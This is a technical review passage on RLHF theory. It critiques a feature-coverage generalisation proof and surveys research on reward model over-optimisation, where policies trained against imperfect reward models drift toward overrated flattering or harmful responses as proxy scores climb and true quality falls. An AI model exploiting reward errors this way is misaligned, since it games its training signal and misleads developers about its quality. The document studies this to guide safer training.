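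Earlier work had difficulty with problems that have infinitely many solutions. Charles and Papailiopoulos prove uniform stability only under an extra assumption about how the solutions for two datasets match up. The assumption holds if each dataset has a single solution, but they call it extremely strict. Li and colleagues' problem has infinitely many solutions whenever the training prompts leave a direction uncovered, because $\theta$ can take any value along it. The feature coverage assumption replaces the matching condition. Two runs may end at distant parameters, but if those parameters differ mainly along uncovered directions, they give nearly the same policy on every prompt.

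Training for longer on preference labels can still harm a policy. In Li and colleagues' problem, the gradient always leads towards the true parameter because the rewards contain no errors to overfit. Preference labels do contain errors, and in Kim and colleagues' summarisation experiment, training for more than one pass over the same batch of comparisons made the policy worse.

### Simulations with missing directions

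Li and colleagues tested the second set of results on artificial problems in which features occupy only 24 of 32 dimensions, or 32 of 38. Each prompt is a random unit vector with two responses. The simulation picks two of the 24 or 32 directions at random, and each response's features are the prompt's component along one of them. The true parameter lies in the same subspace as the features.

They trained on between 7 and 22 prompts and estimated the suboptimality gap on 15,000 new ones. Each training prompt has only two responses, so it covers at most one dimension, and even 22 prompts leave part of the subspace uncovered. They compared the exact stationary point with the results of gradient ascent after $50n^2$ steps and stochastic gradient ascent after $10n^4$ steps (2.3 million for the largest training set). They report that the gap followed the predicted $n^{-1/2}$ trend for all three.

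The range is too narrow to establish that exponent. Between 7 and 22 prompts, $n^{-1/2}$ falls only from 0.38 to 0.21, and $1/n$ is almost linear in $n^{-1/2}$, with a correlation above 0.99. A gap that fell like $1/n$ would therefore look much the same on their plot, apart from the intercept. Two subspaces of similar size are also too few to show that the gap does not depend on dimension.

Another experiment varied the number of training steps, using either 7 or 10 training prompts and features confined to 14 of 18 dimensions. The gap on new prompts kept falling as training continued, for both kinds of gradient ascent. This supports the prediction that longer training does no harm when the rewards are exact.

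## How much the feature coverage assumption does by itself

Li and colleagues prove their guarantee using algorithmic stability, concentration inequalities and an analysis of gradient ascent. Much of this is unnecessary, because when the rewards are known exactly, the feature coverage assumption gives a far stronger bound in a few lines. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions of feature coverage and known rewards.

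### Prompts are not feedback

Li and colleagues conclude that RLHF can learn policies that generalise "solely from limited feedback". But their learner needs the exact reward of every response to each training prompt, which no finite number of preference labels provides. If two responses are about equally good, measuring the difference in their rewards to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels. With 100 prompts and four responses to each, there are 300 such differences, which would take 120,000 labels if each were measured separately.

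A linear reward would reduce this number, but the stability theorem does not show by how much. Tang and colleagues account for prompts and labels separately, and use their bound to advise on how to divide a budget among prompts, sampled responses and preference labels.

### A shorter proof

Let $D$ be the limit on the length of $\theta^*$. Li and colleagues allow a stationary point $\theta_S$ to be up to three times as long, so $\theta_S$ and $\theta^*$ are at most $4D$ apart. (The $B$ in their theorem is then $3D$.) Under the feature coverage assumption, the error in the score of any response is

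$$\langle\theta^*-\theta_S,\ \phi(x,a)\rangle=\langle\theta^*-\theta_S,\ V_S\,b_S(x,a)\rangle+\langle\theta^*-\theta_S,\ r_S(x,a)\rangle.$$

The first term is zero, because $V_S$ is symmetric and $V_S(\theta^*-\theta_S)=0$ at a stationary point. The second is at most $4D\tau_n$, because the remainder has length at most $\tau_n$. When no score is off by more than $\Delta$, the divergence between the two policies is at most $\Delta^2/2$, so the identity for the suboptimality gap gives

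$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_S)=\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]\ \le\ 8D^2\tau_n^2.$$

With $D=1$, $\tau_n=1/n$ and $n=100$, the gap is at most 0.0008, whereas $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.1. For features of length at most 1 and 99% confidence, the two sampling terms in the published bound alone add up to 7.3, although the reference policy's gap is at most 0.5 before any training.

Li and colleagues' appendix contains what is needed to derive the shorter bound, though they do not state it. Their central lemma compares any two parameters with small gradients. The true parameter has zero gradient on every training set, so applying the lemma to $\theta_S$ and $\theta^*$ bounds the gap by a multiple of $\sqrt{\tau_n}$. This gives the $n^{-1/2}$ rate without using stability. The lemma does not give the faster rate because of a sign error in its formula for the divergence, which makes the result looser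 but not false. The formula adds two terms when it should subtract one from the other. With the correct sign, the terms nearly cancel when the parameters give similar scores, leaving a remainder that is quadratic in the difference.

The shorter bound involves no probability. It holds for each prompt separately, so new prompts could come from a different distribution, as long as the assumption holds for them too. The assumption is strong enough to allow this because it already guarantees that training has covered nearly everything a new prompt could depend on.

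### What stability adds

The published rate is slower because of how the proof divides up the gap. Suppose the training prompts happen to be hard, so that the optimal policy scores 0.1 less on them than on average. The policy at the stationary point is nearly the same as the optimal one, so it also scores about 0.1 less. The concentration error is then 0.1 and the generalisation error about −0.1, so they nearly cancel. Each error is of order $n^{-1/2}$, but their sum, the gap, shrinks faster. Li and colleagues bound the two errors separately and add the bounds, which loses the cancellation.

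Training normally stops before the gradient reaches zero, and stability might seem to matter more there. Suppose the final gradient has length $g$, and $s$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V_S$ at the final parameter. The parameter error in the covered directions is then at most $g/s$, as Li and colleagues also show. Repeating the argument above gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \tfrac12\Big(\frac{Lg}{s}+4D\tau_n\Big)^2.$$

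This does not use stability either. They prove that $g$ falls like $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ steps of gradient ascent. So if $s$ stays away from zero, the gap is of order $1/T+1/n^2$, compared with their $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$.

Gradient ascent never moves the parameter along an uncovered direction, so if a learner starts from the reference policy, where $\theta=0$, the parameter's component along those directions stays at zero. The uncovered part of the error then has length at most $D$, compared with $4D$ for an arbitrary stationary point. In the example with 100 prompts, this lowers the bound on the gap after full convergence from 0.0008 to 0.00005.

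### Features that every response shares

In the example with one prompt and features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the remainder has length 1 for every $n$, although training finds the optimal policy. With the true parameter $(5,1)$, $D$ is at least $\sqrt{26}$, and the shorter bound allows a gap of 208 when the actual gap is zero.

The same failure occurs with any feature map that has a constant coordinate, or one that depends only on the prompt. The remedy is again to subtract the features of one response $a_0$ to each prompt. This centring replaces $\phi(x,a)$ with

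$$\psi(x,a)=\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a_0).$$

It leaves the policies, the training gradient and the gap unchanged, and in the example it reduces both the remainder and the bound to zero.

The shorter proof still works with $\tau_n$ redefined as the longest centred remainder. By the triangle inequality, centring at most doubles the length of the longest remainder, so when the original assumption holds, using the centred one loosens the bound by at most a factor of four. The centred assumption also holds in many cases where the original one fails.

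### Training sets that miss something

Another problem, which centring does not fix, is that the assumption applies to every training set, including one made of $n$ copies of a single prompt. The directions this set covers do not depend on $n$, so its remainders can shrink like $1/n$ only if they are already zero. Every prompt would then have to cover the features of all the others, and a single training prompt would be enough to learn the optimal policy everywhere.

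A more reasonable version of the assumption would require good coverage only with high probability over randomly drawn training sets. The shorter proof still works, because it uses only the set the policy was trained on. The stability proof does not carry over directly, because it takes the worst case over all pairs of training sets that differ in one prompt.

When a feature direction is rare in the training data, the stability parameter can be large even if two training sets lead to the same policy. Suppose each prompt has two responses with opposite features, $\pm(1,0)$ for 99 of 100 training prompts and $\pm(0,1)$ for the other. If the responses are about equally likely, the eigenvalues of $V_S$ are about 0.99 and 0.01. For two such sets, the second term in $\Gamma_1$ is about 240,000 when $D=1$, which makes the stability parameter about 2,700, although all the rewards lie between −1 and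 1. But both sets determine both coordinates of $\theta^*$, so they lead to exactly the same policy. The small eigenvalue affects how long training takes but doesn't change an exact stationary point.

Replacing the one rare prompt leaves the new policy with no information about $\theta_2$, so it may do badly on every prompt that depends on $\theta_2$. The uniform stability parameter cannot be small in this case, because it measures the change on the worst prompt. But if such prompts make up about 1% of the distribution, the average loss is small.

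### An average guarantee without the assumption

With exact rewards, one can bound the average loss without assuming coverage. Li and colleagues' paper does not include this argument, but proofs about online learning often use similar ones. Suppose a policy is trained to convergence on the first $t$ prompts, starting from the reference policy, and let $e_t$ be the part of $\theta^*$ that these prompts leave undetermined. If the policy's largest error in a reward difference on the next prompt drawn is $M$, its gap on that prompt is at most $M^2/8$.

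Training on that prompt as well removes the error. The two responses concerned have features at most $2L$ apart, so the squared length of the undetermined part must fall by at least $M^2/(4L^2)$. Therefore

$$\text{gap on prompt }t+1\ \le\ \frac{L^2}{2}\big(\|e_t\|^2-\|e_{t+1}\|^2\big).$$

The squared length starts at $D^2$ or less and cannot fall below zero, so the gaps on $n$ successive prompts add up to at most $L^2D^2/2$. Each prompt was new to the policy tested on it. The expected gaps of the $n$ policies, trained on 0 to $n-1$ prompts, therefore average at most

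$$\frac{L^2D^2}{2n}.$$

With $D=L=1$ and 100 prompts, the bound on the average gap is 0.005. The bound contains neither eigenvalues nor the number of dimensions, so it is dimension-free in a stronger sense than the published theorem. However, $D$ can grow with the number of dimensions. If the reward depends on 1,000 features with a weight of 1 each, $D^2$ is 1,000, and lowering the bound to 0.05 takes 10,000 prompts.

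This argument also fits Li and colleagues' simulations better than the feature coverage assumption does. The features have 24 dimensions and each prompt covers at most one, so the longest possible remainder is at least 0.84 after 7 prompts and at least 0.29 after 22, where the longest feature vector has length 1. Remainders this large were possible even though they describe the simulations as satisfying the assumption, and the policies still improved on average.

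### More responses than dimensions

Li and colleagues' proofs of their theorems on the suboptimality gap rely on the assumption that the feature vectors of all the responses to a prompt are linearly independent, although the theorems do not list it. The proofs use it to show that $V_S(\theta)$ covers the same directions for every $\theta$.

Independence allows each prompt at most $d$ responses, so a model with 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already has too many one-token responses. Independence also conflicts with the uncentred coverage assumption. If a prompt's feature vectors are independent, none of them is a combination of their differences, so a training set made of copies of that prompt always leaves a remainder that the differences don't cover.

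The proofs don't need independence, because the covered directions are the same for all policies that give positive probability to the same responses. But dropping independence changes what coverage means for a language model, because one prompt has an enormous number of possible responses. Their differences might span all 4,096 dimensions. Every remainder would then be zero after a single prompt, and the exact optimum on that prompt would determine $\theta^*$. But many of the directions would depend on responses that the policy almost never gives, so their eigenvalues would be tiny. A learner that stops at a small positive gradient, or samples its responses, would learn almost nothing along them. A more useful measure of coverage for a real learner is therefore the number of directions with eigenvalues large enough for it to learn along them.

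### How many directions language models use

Li and colleagues justify limited coverage by noting that features typically lie on a low-dimensional manifold. However, the coverage assumption concerns linear subspaces, and a curved low-dimensional manifold can span a high-dimensional subspace. For example, the points $(t,t^2,\dots,t^d)$ form a one-dimensional curve, but no proper subspace of $\mathbb{R}^d$ contains them all.

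*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) measures something close to the feature covariance for one prompt, with single tokens as the responses. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its internal state with a vector for that token. These vectors act as the features, and Picozzi computes their covariance under the model's own next-token probabilities. In models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to $1/i$ for $i$ between 2 and 80.

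Such a slow decline has no natural cut-off. A common measure of effective dimension is

$$N(\alpha)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha},$$

which counts a direction almost fully if its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is well above the threshold $\alpha$, and hardly at all if it is well below. If the $1/i$ pattern continued over 4,096 directions, with the largest eigenvalue equal to 1, the effective dimension would be about 370 at a threshold of 0.01 and 1,630 at 0.001. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that when eigenvalues follow a power law, the effective dimension keeps growing as the threshold falls.

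A $1/i$ spectrum is also far too flat for remainders that shrink like $1/n$. If each training prompt covered one more direction, starting with those of highest variance, the uncovered directions would still hold 42% of the variance after 100 prompts. The root-mean-square remainder would then be 65% of the root-mean-square feature length, instead of the 1% that $1/n$ implies. For the remainder to shrink like $1/n$, the eigenvalues would have to fall about as fast as $1/i^3$. The remainder would shrink faster if each prompt covered many directions. The measurement also uses single tokens, and the features of whole responses may behave differently.

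Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, represent each whole response as a vector of 4,096 numbers from a frozen language encoder and examine the differences between pairs. Their figures imply that the 15 directions in which these differences vary most account for about 43% of the total variance. If a learner covered only those directions, the part of the differences it missed would have a root-mean-square length of about 75% of the typical difference. The researchers drew the two responses in each pair independently from the whole collection, so some of this variation reflects different topics rather than different answers to the same prompt.

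*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives a lower estimate, but for the covariance of gradients rather than features. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 100 directions held 95% of the total variance. Those estimates used only 200 text samples, which can reveal at most 200 directions, and the paper warns against treating them as stable. Even if they were right, the other 5% would leave a root-mean-square remainder of 22%.

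Larger models may not make coverage easier. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) varied the width of the feed-forward layers in models with 70 to 250 million parameters. One measure of effective dimension grew almost in proportion to the width, while a stricter one grew more slowly and less regularly.

Language models use feature directions with little variance, so it can matter if training misses them. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tested this on multiple-choice science questions. Keeping only the 50 highest-variance directions of the final features cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 97% to 31%, while removing those 50 and keeping the rest left it at 97%. A reward that behaved like this would have large weights on low-variance features, which means a large $D$ in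 the theory. They also found that DPO raised the effective dimension of the features, whereas the coverage theory keeps the features fixed during training.

Human preferences may need fewer directions than this. A remainder does no harm if it is perpendicular to the part of $\theta^*$ that training has not found, so coverage matters only along directions people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked a language model to suggest ten considerations relevant to a choice, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or suspense in films, and found a direction for each in the encoder's features. They then fitted each participant's preferences from 20 choices. Fits restricted to these ten directions predicted held-out choices better than fits restricted to ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films, and at least as well as fits restricted to the ten directions of greatest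 variance. They did not run this experiment on language-model responses, where the 15 considerations they found accounted for only 6% of the variance.

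## Whether a reward model stays accurate once a policy is optimised against it

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training data. Those who think the reward must be estimated accurately aim for a low error on this test. Critics agree that a low error is desirable but doubt that it stays low once a policy is trained against the reward model, because that training also favours responses that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

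### Safe and unsafe data

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low error guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its normalised regret, which is 0 for the best policy under the true reward and 1 for the worst. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability of a prompt and response in the reward model's training data. They call $\mu$ safe, for an error level $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $G$, if the regret is below $G$ for every policy that is optimal under any reward model $\hat r$ with

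$$\frac{\mathbb E_\mu\big[|\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a)|\big]}{\text{range}(r)}\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

If the data give every prompt and response some probability, a small enough error is always sufficient. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper, states the condition as

$$\varepsilon\ <\ \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(r)}\cdot\min_{x,a}\mu(x,a)\cdot G,$$

where $\gamma$ is now the rate at which an agent discounts later rewards, and $\text{range}(J)$ is the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies. For a single prompt that keeps recurring, this reduces to $\varepsilon<G\min\mu/\sqrt2$. The condition is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. It depends on the rarest response in the data, which for a language model has a probability of practically zero.

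The converse is the critics' main theorem. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, the data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $G$ and the responses it uses make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model can then be exact on all other responses and overrate these enough to make that policy optimal.

Take one prompt with a correct answer worth 1, a vague answer worth 0.8 and a harmful answer worth 0, and let $G=0.5$. The regret reaches 0.5 only if the policy gives the harmful answer, so the data are safe if no reward model with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ puts that answer at the top, alone or tied. There are three cheapest ways to put it there. The reward model can raise the harmful answer to 1, move both the harmful and the correct answer to 0.8, or lower the other two answers to 0. The data are therefore safe exactly when

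$$\mu_h>\varepsilon,\qquad 0.8\mu_h+0.2\mu_c>\varepsilon,\qquad \mu_c+0.8\mu_v>\varepsilon,$$

where the subscripts stand for harmful, correct and vague. With $\varepsilon=0.02$:

| Correct | Vague | Harmful | Smallest error that puts the harmful answer at the top | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.01 | No |
| 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.2% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 0.0196 | No |

The first dataset has so few harmful answers that their scores barely affect the error. The third has enough harmful answers to pass the first test but almost no correct answers, so a reward model can underrate the correct ones with little increase in its error. Fluri and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, a set of linear inequalities like these always describes the safe distributions. Working out the inequalities requires the true reward, so a developer could not use them to check a real dataset.

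Sometimes no distribution is safe. If harmful answers come in 50 styles, such as different languages or, in Fluri's example, text with a cat emoji in place of every space, their shares of the distribution cannot all exceed 2%. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, at least one style is therefore always rare enough for the reward model to overrate.

### What a penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues prove that, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already optimal for the penalised objective. But they also prove that data with too few of the worst responses are unsafe, however strong the penalty is. For RLHF with a KL penalty, they prove separately that comparisons sampled from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that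 the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

For example, suppose the correct answer has a true reward of 1, the harmful answer has a true reward of 0, and the reference policy gives the harmful answer once in 10,000 times. With $\beta=0.5$, if the reward model scores the harmful answer at 7.9, the policy optimised against it gives that answer 99% of the time. The reward model's expected error is still only 0.0008, because the harmful answer is so rare in the data.

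The example depends on a score far outside the range of the true rewards. If the developer clips scores at 2 and the correct answer is scored correctly, the harmful answer can score at most 1 point higher, and the policy gives the harmful answer at most 0.07% of the time. With $\beta=0.05$, the same 1-point lead multiplies the harmful answer's probability relative to the correct answer's by $e^{20}$, and the policy almost always gives the harmful answer. The theorem is therefore compatible with the earlier guarantees for KL-regularised training, which assumed bounded rewards and weakened exponentially as $\beta$ fell.

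These are worst-case results, because a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri leaves open how often such cases explain real failures. The results also allow the reward model to be any function. A linear model cannot raise the score of one style without changing the scores of others with similar features, which rules out many of the bad cases. But in Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, one unlucky label was enough to produce a harmful linear model.

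### How much an error can grow

Tang and colleagues bound the damage for a particular policy instead of asking whether any bad policy exists. They assume that the true and learned rewards lie between 0 and 1. The developer scores a policy $\pi$ on $n$ prompts with $K$ responses to each, using the learned reward and a clipped estimate of the KL penalty. Call this measured score $\hat J$. Its distance from the true objective splits into three errors:

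$$\hat J-J=\underbrace{\hat J-J_{\hat r,\tau}}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{J_{\hat r,\tau}-J_{\hat r}}_{\text{KL clipping}}+\underbrace{J_{\hat r}-J}_{\text{reward shift}}.$$

Here $J_{\hat r}$ is the objective with the learned reward in place of the true one, and $J_{\hat r,\tau}$ is the same objective with the penalty clipped at a threshold $\tau$. More prompts and responses shrink the sampling error but do not affect the other two.

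The reward shift is where prediction error enters. Both objectives contain the same KL penalty, so it cancels and leaves the average of $\Delta=\hat r-r$ over the policy's own responses. Write $\mu_\pi$ for the distribution of prompts and responses that the policy produces, and $w=\mu_\pi/\mu$ for how much more common each pair is under the policy than in the reward model's training data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

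$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|=\big|\mathbb E_\mu[w\Delta]\big|\ \le\ \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]}}_{C(\pi)}\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[\Delta^2]}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is 1 if the policy matches the training data and grows as it moves away. (It equals $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions.)

With a root-mean-square training error of 0.1 and a coefficient of 3, the bound is 0.3. A policy that appears to earn an average reward of 0.8 might really earn 0.5. Reducing the bound to 0.05 at the same coefficient would require a mean squared error 36 times smaller. If that error falls like $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels, this would take about 36 times as many labels.

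The bound is exact if the reward model's errors fall on the responses that the policy shifts towards. Suppose one ninth of the training responses are flattering, and the trained policy gives only flattering ones. Then $w=9$ on those responses and $C(\pi)=3$. If the reward model overrates them by 0.3 and is right about all the others, its training error is exactly 0.1 and the policy's score is too high by 0.3. If its error were instead 0.1 on every response, the score would be off by at most 0.1, however far the policy moved. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether training moves the policy towards the reward model's mistakes.

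The coefficient is at most the product of a prompt shift and a policy shift:

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho_{\text{label}}}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\Big)^2\Big]},\qquad
C_{\text{pol}}=\sup_x\sqrt{\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]}.$$

In these formulas, $\rho_{\text{label}}$ is the distribution of prompts that annotators saw and $\rho$ is the distribution the policy will receive. Suppose 10% of the labelled prompts concern programming, but half of the prompts the policy will receive do. The prompt shift is then 1.67, and if the policy shift is 1.8, their product is 3. A developer could reduce the prompt shift by labelling more programming prompts, and the policy shift by keeping the policy closer to the reference policy or by labelling newer responses. The policy shift is measured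 on the worst prompt, so a drastic change in the policy on a single prompt can make the bound useless.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can shift. At $\beta=0.5$, the probability ratio is at most 7.4, so $C_{\text{pol}}$ is at most $\sqrt{7.4}$, or about 2.7. The policy's suboptimality gap can also be smaller than the inflation in its score. If the learner maximises the penalised objective exactly and there is no prompt shift, Wu and colleagues' bound limits the gap to 0.15 for the same training error of 0.1.

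### Limits on any method

No algorithm can avoid dependence on coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that can query a fixed, imperfect reward model as often as it likes. For a single prompt, let $s$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. Let $C_*^2 \ge 16$ be an upper bound on the average of $\pi^*(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ over responses from $\pi^*$, the policy the learner must match. For every algorithm, there is a problem where its expected reward is at least $\tfrac14C_*s$ below that of $\pi^*$. With $s=0.1$ and $C_*=4$, the gap is at least 0.1. $C_*$ is Tang and colleagues' policy shift, applied to the comparison policy $\pi^*$ on one prompt.

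Common methods can do worse than this limit. Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain a bad one with an inflated score. Huang and colleagues show that the loss can grow like $s\sqrt N$, and that even the best $N$ can leave a loss of order $s^{2/3}$ instead of $s$. They also cite a result that KL regularisation can miss the optimal rate for every choice of $\beta$.

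A chi-squared penalty does attain it. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,a)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, this policy makes a response at most 11 times as likely, whereas a KL penalty of the same strength allows a factor of 22,026. Huang and colleagues approximate the policy by sampling many responses and accepting some at random. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-$N$ accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while their method's accuracy did not fall.

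### Clipping, prompts and samples

Developers estimate the KL penalty from the log-ratio $\ell=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}$ of each sampled response. A few extreme ratios can make the estimate very noisy, so many developers clip $\ell$ to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. This introduces an error that sampling more data does not reduce. Tang and colleagues bound it by $\beta\,\mathbb E[(|\ell|-\tau)_+]$, which is $\beta$ times the average amount clipped. If $|\ell|$ exceeds $\tau$ for 5% of responses, by 4 on average, and $\beta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.02.

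A lower threshold means more clipping error but less sampling error. At confidence $1-\delta$, the sampling bound is $(1+2\beta\tau)\alpha$, where

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}.$$

A small increase in $\tau$ raises this bound at the rate $2\beta\alpha$ and reduces the clipping error at the rate $\beta P(|\ell|>\tau)$. These rates are equal when the developer clips a fraction $2\alpha$ of the responses. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each and 99% confidence, the developer would clip the 5.2% of responses with the largest $|\ell|$.

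With 100 prompts, the rule clips 52% of responses, and with 26 or fewer it sets $\tau=0$, which removes the penalty. Choosing $\tau$ this way minimises the bound on the error in measuring a fixed policy's objective, but it would be a bad way to train a policy, because the penalty may be needed most when the dataset is small. The theorem also assumes that the developer fixes $\tau$ before seeing the data, and Tang and colleagues call choosing it from the same sample a heuristic.

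Their rule for the number of responses per prompt has the same limitation. If every response costs the same and prompts are free, the bound favours one response to each of as many prompts as possible. If processing a new prompt costs $c_p$ and generating a response costs $c_r$, the best number is

$$K^*=\max\Big\{1,\ \Big(\frac{c_p}{c_r}\Big)^{2/3}\Big\}.$$

A prompt that costs eight times as much as a response, such as a long document with a one-line question, justifies four responses. A refinement replaces the formula behind that number with $\sqrt{(c_p/c_r)(\sigma_r^2/\sigma_p^2)}$, where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance among responses to the same prompt and $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between prompts. With equal costs and nine times as much variance among responses as between prompts, the refined formula gives three responses per prompt. Many training methods need more than one response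 anyway, because they learn by comparing responses to the same prompt.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis gives no such rule for the number of preference labels. More labels should reduce the training error, and labels on responses closer to the policy's own should reduce the coefficient, but the bound takes the training error as given. They also note that a developer usually cannot measure this error using comparisons, because it is defined relative to the true reward.

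Aouad and colleagues do connect labels to how far the policy should move. In their model of independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy with divergence $\kappa$ from the starting model, trained on $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\kappa,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The divergence should therefore grow like $\log(pM)$. A hundred times as many labels justifies only about 4.6 more units of divergence. Their language-model experiments do not test this advice on divergence, because for each reward model they chose the amount of optimisation that gave the highest true reward, which a developer would not know.

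### Over-optimisation in experiments

Researchers usually study this problem with a "gold" reward model that stands in for people. They train a smaller proxy on its labels, optimise a policy against the proxy, and track both scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established the pattern with a 6-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, the gold score followed

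$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$, so halving $b$ doubles both the peak's distance and height. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Some of their results support aiming for low prediction error. Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more data or a larger model. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, and its effect was much like that of stopping training early.

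Later work found a weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but that models of similar accuracy could produce very different ones. Accuracy predicted policy quality better for best-of-$n$ than for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas the training gradient depends on their differences. If two responses are equally likely, a reward difference of 0.01 gives a gradient 100 times smaller than a difference of 1. This result is a reason to distrust accuracy as a measure, but it does not involve a policy exploiting the reward model's errors.

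The rise and fall also occurs with current models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of written criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to questions from a different benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

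| Model size | Medical: peak (%) | Medical: steps 400–600 (%) | Science: peak (%) | Science: steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

These are the stronger judge's scores. Over the same late steps, the average reward on the training questions was between 93% and 98%, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen no problem. A constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would change every score on a curve by the same amount. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, which raised the late scores by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science. Their reward came from written criteria rather than preference labels, so the experiment is indirect evidence about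 reward models trained on comparisons.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, provide the most direct evidence against selecting reward models by accuracy. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Some judges answered immediately and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but the policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. By the end of training, the policies' ratings had fallen from their peaks by an average of 60 points with the immediate judges and 130 with the reasoning judges.

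Accuracy was also a poor guide to policy quality among judges of the same type. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. In another comparison, the policy of a trained reasoning judge peaked at a score of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had no training for the task. The policies learned from fresh comparisons of their own responses throughout, so on-policy collection did not prevent the decline when the judge stayed fixed.

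But the gold judge also answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may have shared preferences with the judges that did well. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the policies in two of the settings, it preferred the immediate judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. Highly rated policies could also have obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the immediate judge's best policy began with the same line. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 also raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, which complicates the case for strong regularisation.

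*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that repeatedly retraining the reward model reduced over-optimisation, although the improvement began to level off after three rounds. This supports collecting new labels as the policy changes. It is also what one would expect if the original problem were simply an inaccurate reward model.

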